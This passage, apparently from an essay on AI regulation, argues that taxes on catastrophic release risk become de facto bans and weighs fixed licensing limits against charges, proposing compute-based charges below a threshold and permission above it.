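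A tax also fails when companies can't pay it. As with near-miss awards, the full charge for living people exceeds the value of a $1 trillion company at any risk above about 1 in 82,000. If the government collects the tax before the release, the company would have to cancel, so the tax works like a ban. If 10^16 future lives count fully, no developer could show that its risk was low enough to make the tax affordable. In practice, the government would have to decide which releases to allow instead of what to charge for them.

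Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* goes further and argues that only licensing, independent testing and the power to stop a project can deal with harm that nobody could pay for afterwards. This is a good argument against relying on lawsuits or ordinary insurance, but it overlooks deposits and taxes, which a government can collect beforehand. However, a developer in a race may be willing to pay even a high tax if it expects to gain much more by winning, and it couldn't pay to exceed a limit that the government can enforce.

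Fixed limits also have drawbacks. They give developers no reason to be safer than the limit requires, they can block a system whose medical benefits would save many lives, and they do little about developers in countries that don't adopt them. A government could combine charges with limits by charging for computing power below a certain level and requiring permission above it. Future people's losses would then matter most in deciding where to set that level and what evidence a developer must provide to exceed it.
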